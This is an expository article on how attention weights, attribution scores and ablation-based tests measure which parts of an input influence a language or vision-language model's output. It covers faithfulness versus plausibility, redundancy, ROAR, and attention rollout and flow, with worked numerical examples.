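# Attention maps, feature attributions and input summaries as evidence of what an AI model prioritises

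## What it means for a model to prioritise part of its input

When a language model answers a question about a document, it computes the answer from the whole document and does not record which sentences determined the answer. The same is true of a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. Anyone with a copy of the model can inspect every number in the computation, but this is of limited help. *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024) gives two reasons: a deep network's calculation is long and hard to follow, and its inputs are tiny things, such as single pixels, that mean little on their own.

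Researchers and users therefore rely on stand-ins. What they want to know is the salience of each part of the input, meaning how much that part matters to what the model does. A salience proxy is any measurement that people use to estimate it, and there are three main kinds:

- Attention weights are numbers inside the model, each between 0 and 1, that give the share one piece of the input receives when the model gathers information for another piece.
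- Attribution scores come from a separate calculation, which assigns each word or image region a number for its contribution to one particular output (people usually display them as a heat map).
- Summaries describe in words, or in a fixed format, what the model took in, and often the model itself writes them.

("Saliency models" in vision science predict where people will look in a picture, which is a different task.)

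### From tokens to an answer

Before a model processes text or an image, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the image into a grid of small patches, which the model also handles as tokens. Each token becomes a list of numbers, and the model passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which updates the list at every position. For example, the three fairly small models that Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) studied in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* have 18, 28 and 32 layers. The updated list at a position is called the hidden state at that position. It describes only the token at first, but ends up describing the token in its context.

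Each layer has many attention heads, which work in parallel to bring in context from other positions. Each head has its own attention weights, which set how much it draws from each of the other positions it has access to. For a given position, the head adds a blend in those proportions. The rest of the layer then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities. Most language models then pick a token, append it to the text and run again for the next one. So "the output" can mean the probability of one token, the token that the model picked, or a whole answer, and a part of the input can affect one of these without affecting another.

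After a few layers, the hidden state at the position of the word "Paris" also carries information from the words around it. Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that attention weights reflect one point in the computation, and by then each position may already hold information from other inputs. A large weight on a position is therefore not quite the same as a large weight on the word originally there.

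### Four things that "the model noticed it" can mean

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, edited pictures of familiar animals so that each had one leg too many, then asked five leading models of the day to count the legs. The models were right 2.12% of the time. Nearly always, they gave the number of legs that the animal normally has. Did they fail to notice the extra leg? That depends on which of four claims the word "notice" is making:

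- The leg was in the input.
- Attention heads gathered information from the patches that show the leg.
- The hidden states encode the leg, so that someone could work out from those numbers that it is there.
- The leg changed the output.

The easiest claim to establish about part of an input is that it was present, but that claim is also the least informative. *HumanVQA* (2026) tested a range of models on 960 questions about images, with and without the image. The models got 57–94% right with the image and 49–60% right without it. Some of the right answers without the image must have been lucky, since the questions came with a list of possible answers, but that makes a right answer even weaker evidence that the picture mattered. The way a model responds doesn't reveal whether it used a picture either. *MIRAGE* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 visual questions with no picture attached. On all three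 benchmarks, the model scored higher when it was asked the question as if a picture were there than when it was told that the picture was missing and asked to guess.

*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used questions for which people had marked the region of the picture that holds the evidence. In the model's deeper layers, the marked region received much more attention than the rest of the image, even when the model's answer was wrong. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) used pictures altered to show, for example, a rabbit with four ears, and did find a difference between right and wrong answers. The altered region received 35.2% more attention on right answers than on wrong ones in one model, and 19.6% more in another. These results are compatible, because a region can receive more attention than its surroundings whether the model is right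 or wrong, and still receive somewhat less when the model is wrong. But if the evidence receives extra attention in both cases, finding that attention does not settle whether the model used the evidence.

Researchers find out what hidden states encode by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from those states. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) date the peak of this work to 2016–2019, when it produced a large catalogue of information present inside models. But a model may not use the information a probe finds. Vo and colleagues trained probes on a small open model to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals in pictures. A probe on the image-processing part was right 95.26% of the time, and one on the last layer of the language part 89.08%. The full model scored 49.71%, which is chance, because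 it answered "four" for almost every picture.

Vo and colleagues conclude that the language part overrides the visual evidence with memorised knowledge. This probably explains most of the result, but the same model is also bad at counting. It scored only 65.52% at telling four plain rectangles from five, where there is nothing to remember.

A more direct check is to delete the property from the hidden states and see whether behaviour changes. Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 and, according to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), concluded that how well a probe can read a property does not correlate with how much the property matters to the task. But an intervention can have no effect even when the model uses the information. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) studied models that pick up a task from examples in the prompt.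 A probe could identify the task with 100% accuracy, yet transplanting hidden states at any single position had no effect. Transplanting nearly all the positions together did carry the task over, so the model was using the information but had spread it across positions.

The cleanest evidence that part of an input changed the output comes from pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. *CounterCount* has 554 such pairs, each made up of a normal picture and a copy with a different number of ears, wheels or similar parts. Across 16 models, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones (people scored 98.9% and 97.5%). The models gave the normal count for 39.1% of the altered pictures. In those cases, the visible alteration did not change the answer, though it may have changed the probabilities behind it. Alzahrani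 and colleagues raised accuracy by 3.3 points by manually strengthening attention to the altered regions, so some of the evidence was available inside the models but underused. This small gain is a best case, because they tried 12 settings and kept the best one for each model.

### Why influence on the output is the main test

Saying that a model prioritised part of its input means that the part made a difference to what the model did. Only the last of the four claims asserts this. The others are at most reasons to expect it, and in the experiments above that expectation failed at each step. An outsider can also check influence by removing the part, running the model again and comparing the outputs, a method called ablation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method to answer the everyday question "what in my input mattered?"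 From here on, "salience" means influence on the output unless stated otherwise.

Defining priority as influence on the output has drawbacks. Information that a model encodes but does not use for one output can still affect later ones. Most people would want to know if a hiring model's hidden states encoded an applicant's ethnicity, even if it had no effect on the current decision. Influence also depends on which output is examined, so a sentence that does not affect the model's choice of a word may still change the tone of the paragraph that follows.

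Influence also does not imply that the model used the material well. When Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of image patches that received the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 points in one model and 11.3 in another, so the models did depend on those patches. But the sharpness of the attention pattern was essentially uncorrelated with whether the answer was correct.

The biggest problem is redundancy. If two parts of the input do the same job, removing one may not change the output, but it seems odd to conclude that the model didn't use it.

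### Faithfulness and plausibility

Any proxy yields an explanation of sorts, such as "the model relied on these words", which can be good in two different ways. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. A claim about which parts of the input mattered is faithful if those parts did influence the output.

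Explanations can be convincing or faithful without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to describe how the model reached it. In this case, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, worse than an obviously bad explanation.

They also argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People cannot tell by looking whether an explanation matches the model's workings, because if they understood the workings they would not need the explanation. Testing whether explanations help people do a task does not measure faithfulness either. Suppose a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust predictions that came with sensible-looking highlights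 and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would show what the model relied on.

Liu and colleagues identified the layers that best locate evidence by comparing attention with regions that people had marked. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, this comparison measures whether attention agrees with people about where the answer is, which is closer to plausibility. Liu and colleagues' other experiment, in which highlighting the attended regions in the image and asking again raised accuracy, is stronger evidence. It shows that the highlighted regions hold useful evidence, but it doesn't show what drove the original answer.

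An explanation is simpler than the process it describes, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose asking how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, rather than requiring perfect faithfulness. Madsen and colleagues, who build models designed to be interpretable, offer a testable version. The scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone changes the input, and the change must be of a kind the model was trained on. The second condition is needed because removing part of an input can distort it, and the model's response may reflect the distortion more than the missing part.

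### Sensitivity and contribution

Two faithful methods can still disagree about how much a part of the input mattered, because they may measure different things. One method may measure sensitivity, which is whether a small change to the part would change the output. Another may measure contribution, which is how much of this particular output is due to the part.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with two investments. Let the capital after ten years be

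C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

and suppose someone put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The final capital is $115,000. It is far more sensitive to the second investment, where an extra dollar returns ten, against $1.05 for the first. But the first contributed $105,000 of the total and the second only $10,000. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar needs the sensitivities, and someone explaining where the money came from needs the contributions. The two are not even in the same units, as *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) notes: sensitivity is in units of output per unit of input, and contribution is simply in units of output.

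A neural network's output can be due entirely to an input to which it has zero sensitivity. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, and is flat after that. At x = 2, the sensitivity is zero because a small change in x doesn't change the output, but the entire output of 1 is due to x. Something similar can happen when a model is already very confident in its answer.

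Measuring contribution requires a comparison. In the investment example, the comparison is with investing nothing. For an image, it might be with a blank picture, and for a sentence, with the same text without that sentence. This reference input is called the baseline, and a different baseline can give a different contribution. The terms for sensitivity and contribution also vary. Bastings and Filippova contrast sensitivity with "saliency", while Ancona and colleagues refer to "local" and "global" attribution, but the distinction is much the same.

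### A three-sentence example

Ancona and colleagues encountered redundancy when studying a network that recognises handwritten digits. They suggest that when many pixels carry the same information, deleting any one of them may barely change the network's score, while deleting several together lowers it.

A model answers a question from a short text of three sentences. Sentence A states the answer. Sentence B also states it, in other words. Sentence C is irrelevant. If the question is where a laboratory is, A might read "The laboratory is in Turin", B "Turin is home to the laboratory" and C "The canteen closes at three". The probability that the model gives to the correct answer depends only on whether it has at least one of A and B:

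| Sentences present | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 |
| A only | 0.9 |
| B only | 0.9 |
| neither A nor B | 0.1 |

Adding or removing C makes no difference in any row. The example is simplified, since in practice a second statement of the same fact would usually raise the model's confidence at least a little.

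## Measuring influence by removing parts of the input

The simplest kind of ablation is leave-one-out, which removes one part of the input at a time and records how far the probability of the original answer falls. In the three-sentence example, removing A, B or C alone doesn't change the probability, so each sentence scores 0. But removing A and B together lowers it by 0.8, so someone who looked only at the leave-one-out scores would wrongly conclude that the model answered without using the text.

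The zeros are correct, but leave-one-out measures only what a part adds when everything else is present, and A adds nothing to a text that already contains B. The joint influence of A and B shows up only when both are removed together, and the leave-one-out scores don't indicate which pair to try. Trying every combination is feasible only for short inputs, since three sentences have 8 subsets and twenty have more than a million.

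For language models, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write the score of part i as

score(i) = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without part i)

where R is the model's response, Q the question and C the text supplied with it. The model does not write a new response after the removal. It only assigns a probability to the old one, which takes a single run. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which becomes tiny for long responses. In the example, removing both A and B costs log 0.9 − log 0.1, or about 2.2 with natural logarithms.

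Scoring n parts takes n + 1 runs, which is a lot of computation for a long document and a large model. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel reduced the computation, sometimes by a factor of 300 or more, by reusing calculations, substituting a smaller model from the same family, and scoring whole paragraphs first, then only the sentences in the highest-scoring ones. The paragraph shortcut assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. This would be wrong for a paragraph made up of A and B, because their scores add up to 0 but the paragraph would score 2.2. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one document, paragraph scores and summed sentence scores had a correlation of 0.97. That is probably a favourable case, because the facts needed for each question are different, not copies of each other.

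### How much redundancy matters in practice

In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) searched long documents for second copies of the evidence, such as a sentence that restates a number from a chart. In one benchmark, about a fifth of the questions had a copy outside the region the benchmark marks as the evidence. Two human reviewers found some copies that the first count missed, which suggests the true share is roughly a third.

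Yuan and colleagues then covered the evidence and asked four models the same questions again. When the input contained a copy, covering the marked region left 76–94% of the correct answers intact, but covering every known copy left only 20–53% intact. So for 41–56% of the correct answers, testing the marked region alone would have wrongly suggested that the answer did not depend on the fact. Covering random lines of the same area changed only 4–10% of answers, so the covering itself was not the main cause. The samples were small (25 to 32 answers per model) and deliberately contained copies, so the percentages show how badly removing a single region fails when there is a copy, not how often it fails overall.

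Removing one region shows whether that region was necessary, while removing every copy of a fact shows whether the answer depended on that fact. Neither test shows which copy the model used. In the three-sentence example, no removal could show this, because A and B are interchangeable in every row of the table.

A model can also hold the information in a passage in its memory, which remains when the passage is removed from the input. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether the effect of removing a passage could distinguish claims the model took from the passage from those it took from memory. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, removing one passage at a time (leave-one-out) scored 0.541 to 0.667 across six models. Removing all the supplied text at once scored only 0.619 to 0.751.

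Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Jevidence*, found a similar pattern in models that choose from a fixed list of answers. Leave-one-out roughly tied with their method on questions where a single passage could change the answer, but did worse where the evidence was duplicated or the model could answer without the text. However, they scored both methods against evidence that people had marked, so their comparison measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

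### Using removal to grade other methods

Researchers also use removal to check attention weights, attribution scores and other proxies. If a method gives its highest scores to the parts that influenced the answer, removing those parts should change the answer more than removing other parts.

To plot a deletion curve, the experimenter removes parts of the input in order of score, highest first, and records the probability of the original answer after each removal. A good ranking makes the probability fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) applies this test to Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, removing one sentence at a time. For an insertion curve, the experimenter starts with everything removed and restores the parts in the same order, and a larger area is better.

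DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, instead grade a selected set r of words or sentences. If p is the probability of the class that the model originally predicted for the input x, then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

High comprehensiveness is good. Despite its name, sufficiency is better when it is low, because a low score means that the selected set is enough to support the prediction. In the example, selecting A alone gives a perfect sufficiency of 0, but its comprehensiveness is also 0, no better than that of the irrelevant C. Selecting both A and B keeps sufficiency at 0 and raises comprehensiveness to 0.8, so only comprehensiveness shows whether a method has found both copies.

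The results depend on how many tokens the experimenter selects, so researchers commonly average over several selection sizes. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022), for instance, uses the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. DeYoung and colleagues are cautious about their own metrics and say that how best to measure faithfulness is an open question.

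Two further metrics are common with language models. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, define the first as

top-k drop = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without the k highest-scored parts)

This tests only the top of the ranking. The second, the linear datamodeling score, tests all the scores together. The experimenter draws m random subsets of the parts, v₁ to vₘ, and for each one keeps the parts in the subset and removes the rest. Let f(v) be the probability of the original response given subset v, and let g(v) be the sum of the scores of the parts in v, which serves as the prediction. Then

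linear datamodeling score = ρ( [f(v₁), …, f(vₘ)], [g(v₁), …, g(vₘ)] )

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if the predictions put the subsets in the right order and around 0 if they are no help.

Suppose that three methods each give the sentences of the example the scores 2, 1 and 0, but in different orders. The table grades them, using all eight subsets for the last column:

| Order, highest score first | Deletion curve, average height (lower is better) | Insertion curve, average height (higher is better) | Top-1 drop | Top-2 drop | Linear datamodeling score |
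|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 2.2 | 0.77 |
| A, C, B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.52 |
| C, A, B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 |

The top-1 drop is useless here because it removes only one sentence. The insertion curve is the same for the first two methods, although the second ranks the irrelevant sentence above B. The deletion curve is the same for the last two, although only one of them ranks the irrelevant sentence first. The linear datamodeling score separates all three methods. Giving A and B equal scores would raise it to 0.82, the highest value possible in this example. It cannot reach 1 because adding up scores implies that two statements of the answer help more than one, which is not true here.

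### When the damaged input is the problem

With all of these metrics, the model's output may change because the altered input is unusual rather than because information was removed. A photograph with most of its pixels painted over, for instance, is unlike anything in an image classifier's training data.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with the average colour, a network's classification accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information a classifier needs, and the original network's accuracy fell mainly because the input was unfamiliar.

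Their solution was to retrain after every removal, a procedure called ROAR (for "remove and retrain"):

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the attribution method under test.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images, and measure how far accuracy falls.

Three well-known gradient-based methods did no better than a random ranking on this test, though some methods that combine many noisy estimates did much better.

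ROAR's basic weakness, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that it tests a new network rather than the one that needs explaining. If a classifier recognises horses by a photographer's watermark, a perfect attribution method would pick out the watermark. But with the watermark removed, the retrained network could learn to recognise horses by their shape. Accuracy would hold up, and the perfect method would score poorly. The same can happen when the input contains redundant information, since accuracy may not fall until every copy is gone. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found that ROAR has a persistent bias towards blurry maps. Training a large language model from scratch for each test would be prohibitively expensive, so ROAR is now rarely used for these models.

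With text, experimenters also have to decide what counts as removal. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the tokens, and note that they could have substituted a placeholder. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes a later method, AT2, which leaves the tokens in place but stops the attention heads from using them. These are different experiments, because deleting a sentence moves everything after it and may leave a "she" or an "it" with nothing to refer to, while a placeholder preserves the positions but shows that something is missing. A text usually still reads normally without one of its sentences, so unnatural inputs are probably less of a problem when removing sentences than when removing scattered words or pixels.

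A mask can also remove too little. As a check, Yuan and colleagues masked facts that seemed to have no copy, and 11–33% of the correct answers stayed correct. For two of the models, many of these answers stayed correct because the input still contained the fact in a place that the search for copies had missed.

### Training a model to accept removal

An alternative is to make removal familiar during training. The two conditions that Madsen and colleagues set for a faithful attribution are meant to guide this. They call the first one agreement:

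|actual change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

The actual change is how much the model's score for an output token moves when someone alters the input. The prediction comes from the attribution scores alone, without running the model on the altered input. The tolerance is ξ. The second condition, validity, requires that the model was trained on the same kind of change. Masking usually fails this condition in ordinary language models because they learn to predict the next token of intact text.

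Madsen and colleagues built Steerling-8B, a model that learns by filling in randomly masked tokens. During training, anywhere from none to all of a block of text may be masked, so masked tokens are normal input for the finished model and mean "no information here". This makes masking valid more or less by design. The model's average benchmark performance came within about 10% of that of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the loss in capability does not look prohibitive.

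The case for agreement is weaker. Steerling-8B's scores for input tokens come from integrated gradients, not from masking the tokens one at a time. This method adds up the output's sensitivity along a path from the mask to the actual token. Training presents either the mask or the token, never a blend of the two, although Madsen and colleagues describe the path as one of states that the model was trained on. The four interpretability metrics they track all concern the model's internal concepts, and none measures whether the token scores predict the effect of masking.

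Using valid masked inputs also doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. If A and B carry the same information, masking A still leaves B. Validity could even make single removals less informative, because a model trained extensively to fill gaps may be good at guessing a masked word from its neighbours, so masking the word would have little effect.

### Controlling how much information remains

A test can also compare methods unfairly by removing more of the input for one method than for another. This problem arose from an attempt to improve on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which treat all selected tokens as equally important. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) proposed softer versions, in which a token's score affects how much of it the test removes.

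Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined a version of this test for language models. The sufficiency test keeps each token with a probability equal to its score and sets the rest to zero. The comprehensiveness test instead sets each token to zero with that probability and keeps the rest. A method that gives higher scores overall therefore keeps more of the text in the sufficiency test, regardless of how good its scores are. On film reviews with a Llama model, the expected number of words kept ranged from 8 to 80 depending on the method. Random scores kept the most words and beat all six established methods compared on sufficiency.

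Huang and Chan correct for this by raising the scores of each method to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π:

(1/m) · (s₁^α + … + sₘ^α) = π

For example, the scores 0.25 and 0.81 average 0.53. With α = ½ they become 0.5 and 0.9, which average 0.7 and are in the same order. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and compare the areas under the resulting curves.

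With this control, random scores came last on average for sufficiency, as they should. For comprehensiveness, they still beat several real methods on both models tested. Most methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan are unsure whether this is because the tasks need a lot of context or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order. The control makes comparisons fairer, but the inputs are still unnatural, since no ordinary text contains words represented entirely by zeros.

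### Why methods built on ablation have an advantage

Huang and Chan's own method had the best average comprehensiveness in these tests. They designed it to spread scores over the whole input, which suits their metric, and they warn that it may do less well on deletion curves, where the order of a few top tokens matters most. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a starker example of a metric that suits certain methods. Some methods guarantee that their scores add up to the total change in the model's output, so they automatically pass any test of that property.

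Ablation metrics give methods built on ablation the same kind of advantage. No method can beat leave-one-out on the top-1 drop, because leave-one-out ranks the parts by the same quantity that the metric measures. ContextCite removes random subsets of the text and fits the scores that best predict the results. The linear datamodeling score then checks how well those scores predict the results of new random removals. With only 32 removals per response, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests. Because the test removals are new, a high score does show that the predictions generalise. But a method based on attention weights or gradients isn't fitted to removal results unless, like AT2, it also learns from ablations.

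If influence means the effect of removal, methods that measure removal should score best on a test that also removes text, and the test is still useful for showing how close a proxy that needs less compute comes to them. The main danger is that the scores and the test share an error. If deleting sentences makes a model behave strangely, that behaviour affects both, and they can agree closely about something that would not happen with natural text.

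A test that does not rely on removal can give a very different result. When *Cited but Unused* ran ContextCite on one model, with 64 removals per claim, it scored 0.507 at distinguishing claims taken from a passage from claims taken from memory, which is chance level. ContextCite was not built to make this distinction, but many people have it in mind when they ask whether a model "used" a source. A fairer comparison of proxies would at least fit the scores with one kind of removal, such as deletion, test them with another, such as replacement with placeholders, and include random removals of the same size as a control.

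## How attention weights become a map

Attention weights take less computation to obtain than removal scores, because the model already computes them while producing its answer. But it computes a huge number of them, and anyone drawing a heat map has to reduce them to one number per word or image patch. There are several ways to do this, and they can rank the parts of the input differently.

### How a head computes its weights

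The standard recipe comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design that most language models still build on. To update one position, an attention head does the following:

1. It multiplies the hidden state at each position by three learned tables of numbers. This gives each position a query, a key and a value, which are all shorter lists of numbers.
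2. It takes the query of the position being updated and computes its dot product with every available key. (To get a dot product, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.)
3. It divides each dot product by √d, where d is the length of the lists. Without this step, the scores would tend to grow with d.
4. It turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total.
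5. It multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.

In symbols, if q is the query and kⱼ is the key at position j, then

weight on j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)), where sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d

For example, suppose that a text consists of a start marker and the sentences A, B and C, each treated as a single token. Vaswani and colleagues used d = 64, so √d is 8. If the dot products are 18.4, 14.3, 8.8 and 0, the scores are about 2.3, 1.8, 1.1 and 0, and the exponentials are about 10, 6, 3 and 1. These add up to 20, so the weights are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. (This ignores the weight that the position gives to itself.)

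The weights always sum to 1, so they are relative. Without A, the weight on B would rise from 0.15 to about 0.21, even though B is unchanged. Adding the same amount to every score would not change the weights, so they don't show whether any token was a good match. A head also cannot give zero weight to everything. When there is nothing useful to gather, much of the weight often goes to the first token, as in this example.

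Each head in each layer has its own three tables, and therefore its own attention weights. The standard version of BERT, an early language model, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it computes about 2.1 million attention weights for a text of 122 tokens.

### The choices behind a heat map

*Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs* (Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha, July 2026) describes a simple way to map what a vision-language model attends to in a chart. For each token of the answer, the method combines the attention that the image tokens receive across all heads and layers of the language part of the model. It then projects the result onto the grid of image patches, giving one map of the chart per answer token. The method is fast because it needs no gradients, and Hutchinson and colleagues checked the maps with a deletion test.

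Pooling the weights across all layers and heads avoids having to pick a layer or a head, but the result depends on the pooling method. Suppose a second head gives the start marker, A, B and C the weights 0.10, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.45. Averaging the two heads puts A (0.30) above C (0.25), but taking the maximum puts C (0.45) above A (0.30). An average can hide a single head that attends strongly to one token, while a maximum can highlight a token because of one head that has little effect on the answer.

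Layers also differ in what they attend to. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, trained a German-to-English translation model and used its attention weights to guess which German word each English word came from. When the model had just read the English word "a" and was about to write "student", earlier layers gave the most weight to "ein" ("a") and later layers to "Schüler" ("student"). Averaging the weights over all layers would therefore mix information about two English words.

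This also makes it unclear which position's weights belong to a given output word. Kobayashi and colleagues tried both the step at which the model writes the word and the next step, at which it reads the word back in. The error rate in the best layer was 47.7% with the writing step and 29.8% with the reading step. The mean error rate over all layers was about 68% for both, so the choice of layer mattered even more than the choice of step. They identified the best layers by checking against alignments made by people, which someone trying to explain a new answer would not have.

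*Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025) makes maps for charts by multiplying attention weights by gradients and adding up the results over layers the user chooses. The researchers also tried multiplying across layers, but preferred adding because it "captured more interesting artifacts". That is a reason to expect the maps to look informative, but it doesn't show that they are faithful. The method also rescales the scores before colouring the image, so the map no longer shows how much of the total attention went to the image, and even the brightest patch may have received only a tiny share.

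### Rollout and flow

Hidden states pick up information from other positions, so the token labels on a heat map are accurate only for the first layer. A weight of 0.9 on position 5 in layer 10 means the head drew heavily on the hidden state there, but token 5 may account for only a small part of that state. With images, the mixing often starts earlier, because the image encoder has usually blended the patches before the language model receives them.

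Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of tracing attention back to the original tokens. Both start by averaging the heads in each layer and adjusting for the fact that a layer adds to the existing hidden state instead of replacing it. If W is a layer's table of attention weights and I is the table in which every position gives all its weight to itself, the adjusted table is

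Â = 0.5·W + 0.5·I

The first method, attention rollout, treats each adjusted weight as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another. To find how much of a token reaches a later position, it multiplies the proportions along each route through the layers and adds the products. This is the same as multiplying the layers' tables together, as *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) shows for a case with two layers.

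The second method, attention flow, treats the adjusted weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes, and computes the largest possible flow through them. A single route can carry only as much as its narrowest link.

Take a text with just A and B, followed by the position from which the model predicts its answer. In layer 1, B gives 0.8 of its attention to A and 0.2 to itself, while A and the last position attend only to themselves. In layer 2, the last position gives 0.9 to B and 0.1 to A. Rollout then gives

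A: 0.05 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.23

B: 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27

The 0.05 and 0.45 are half of the layer 2 weights. The 0.4 and 0.6 are what B's mixture contains of A and of B after the same adjustment in layer 1. The different methods give:

| Method | A | B | Last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in layer 2 only | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Rollout | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Flow | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Rollout without the adjustment | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0 |

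Layer 2 on its own makes B look nine times as important as A, but much of the information the last position received from B had come from A. How much depends on the adjustment, without which A would score well above B. The adjustment splits the weight equally between old and new information, and Abnar and Zuidema assumed this split for every layer rather than measuring it. Flow gives A and B the same score. Its scores don't sum to 1, because it computes each token's maximum separately and routes to different tokens can use the same capacity.

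Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small six-layer model, which they trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They compared the scores with a form of leave-one-out that replaces each token with a placeholder. In the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for ordinary attention weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. However, ordinary weights in the first layer reached 0.69, so a map of that layer alone would have done about as well. On a larger model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, they compared the methods with gradients instead, and all three did badly, with correlations of 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14 in the last layer.

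Flow also takes a lot of computation. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of the text multiplies the computation by about 4 for rollout and about 16 for flow, which probably rules out flow for long documents.

Both methods also favour early tokens in models that write text, because each position in these models has access only to itself and earlier positions. Every later position can draw on the first token, but few can draw on the last ones. Suppose that every position in a three-token text spreads its attention evenly over the positions it has access to. After two layers, rollout attributes 0.32 of the last position to the first token and 0.24 to the second, only because more positions have access to the first. Abnar and Zuidema, whose model had no such restriction, recommend correcting for how many positions each one has access to.

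### Taking the values into account

Rollout and flow use only the weights, but a head adds up weights multiplied by values. Kobayashi and colleagues write the output of a head at position i as

yᵢ = αᵢ₁·f(x₁) + … + αᵢₙ·f(xₙ)

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight on position j, and f(xⱼ) is the value there after a final learned transformation. If f(xⱼ) is close to zero, position j adds almost nothing, however large its weight. They therefore measure the length of the whole product, ‖αᵢⱼ·f(xⱼ)‖, where length means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the example, it might work out like this:

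| Token | Attention weight | Length of value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| A | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.15 | 2 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

The start marker has the largest weight but contributes the least, under 1% of the sum of the products. A and B contribute equally, although A has twice B's weight.

The start marker's numbers are extreme, but Kobayashi and colleagues found the pattern in real data. They ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT, which places a separator token after each paragraph. The separators received large weights and had short values. Across heads and passages, the rank correlation between weight and value length was −0.69 for separators but only −0.06 for ordinary tokens, whose value lengths typically stayed within about 22% of their average. Correcting for value length therefore matters most for special tokens and punctuation,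 and often changes the ranking of ordinary words only modestly. It tends to raise rare words, because their values were longer. In the translation model, the correction lowered the error rate in the best layer from 29.8% to 25.0%.

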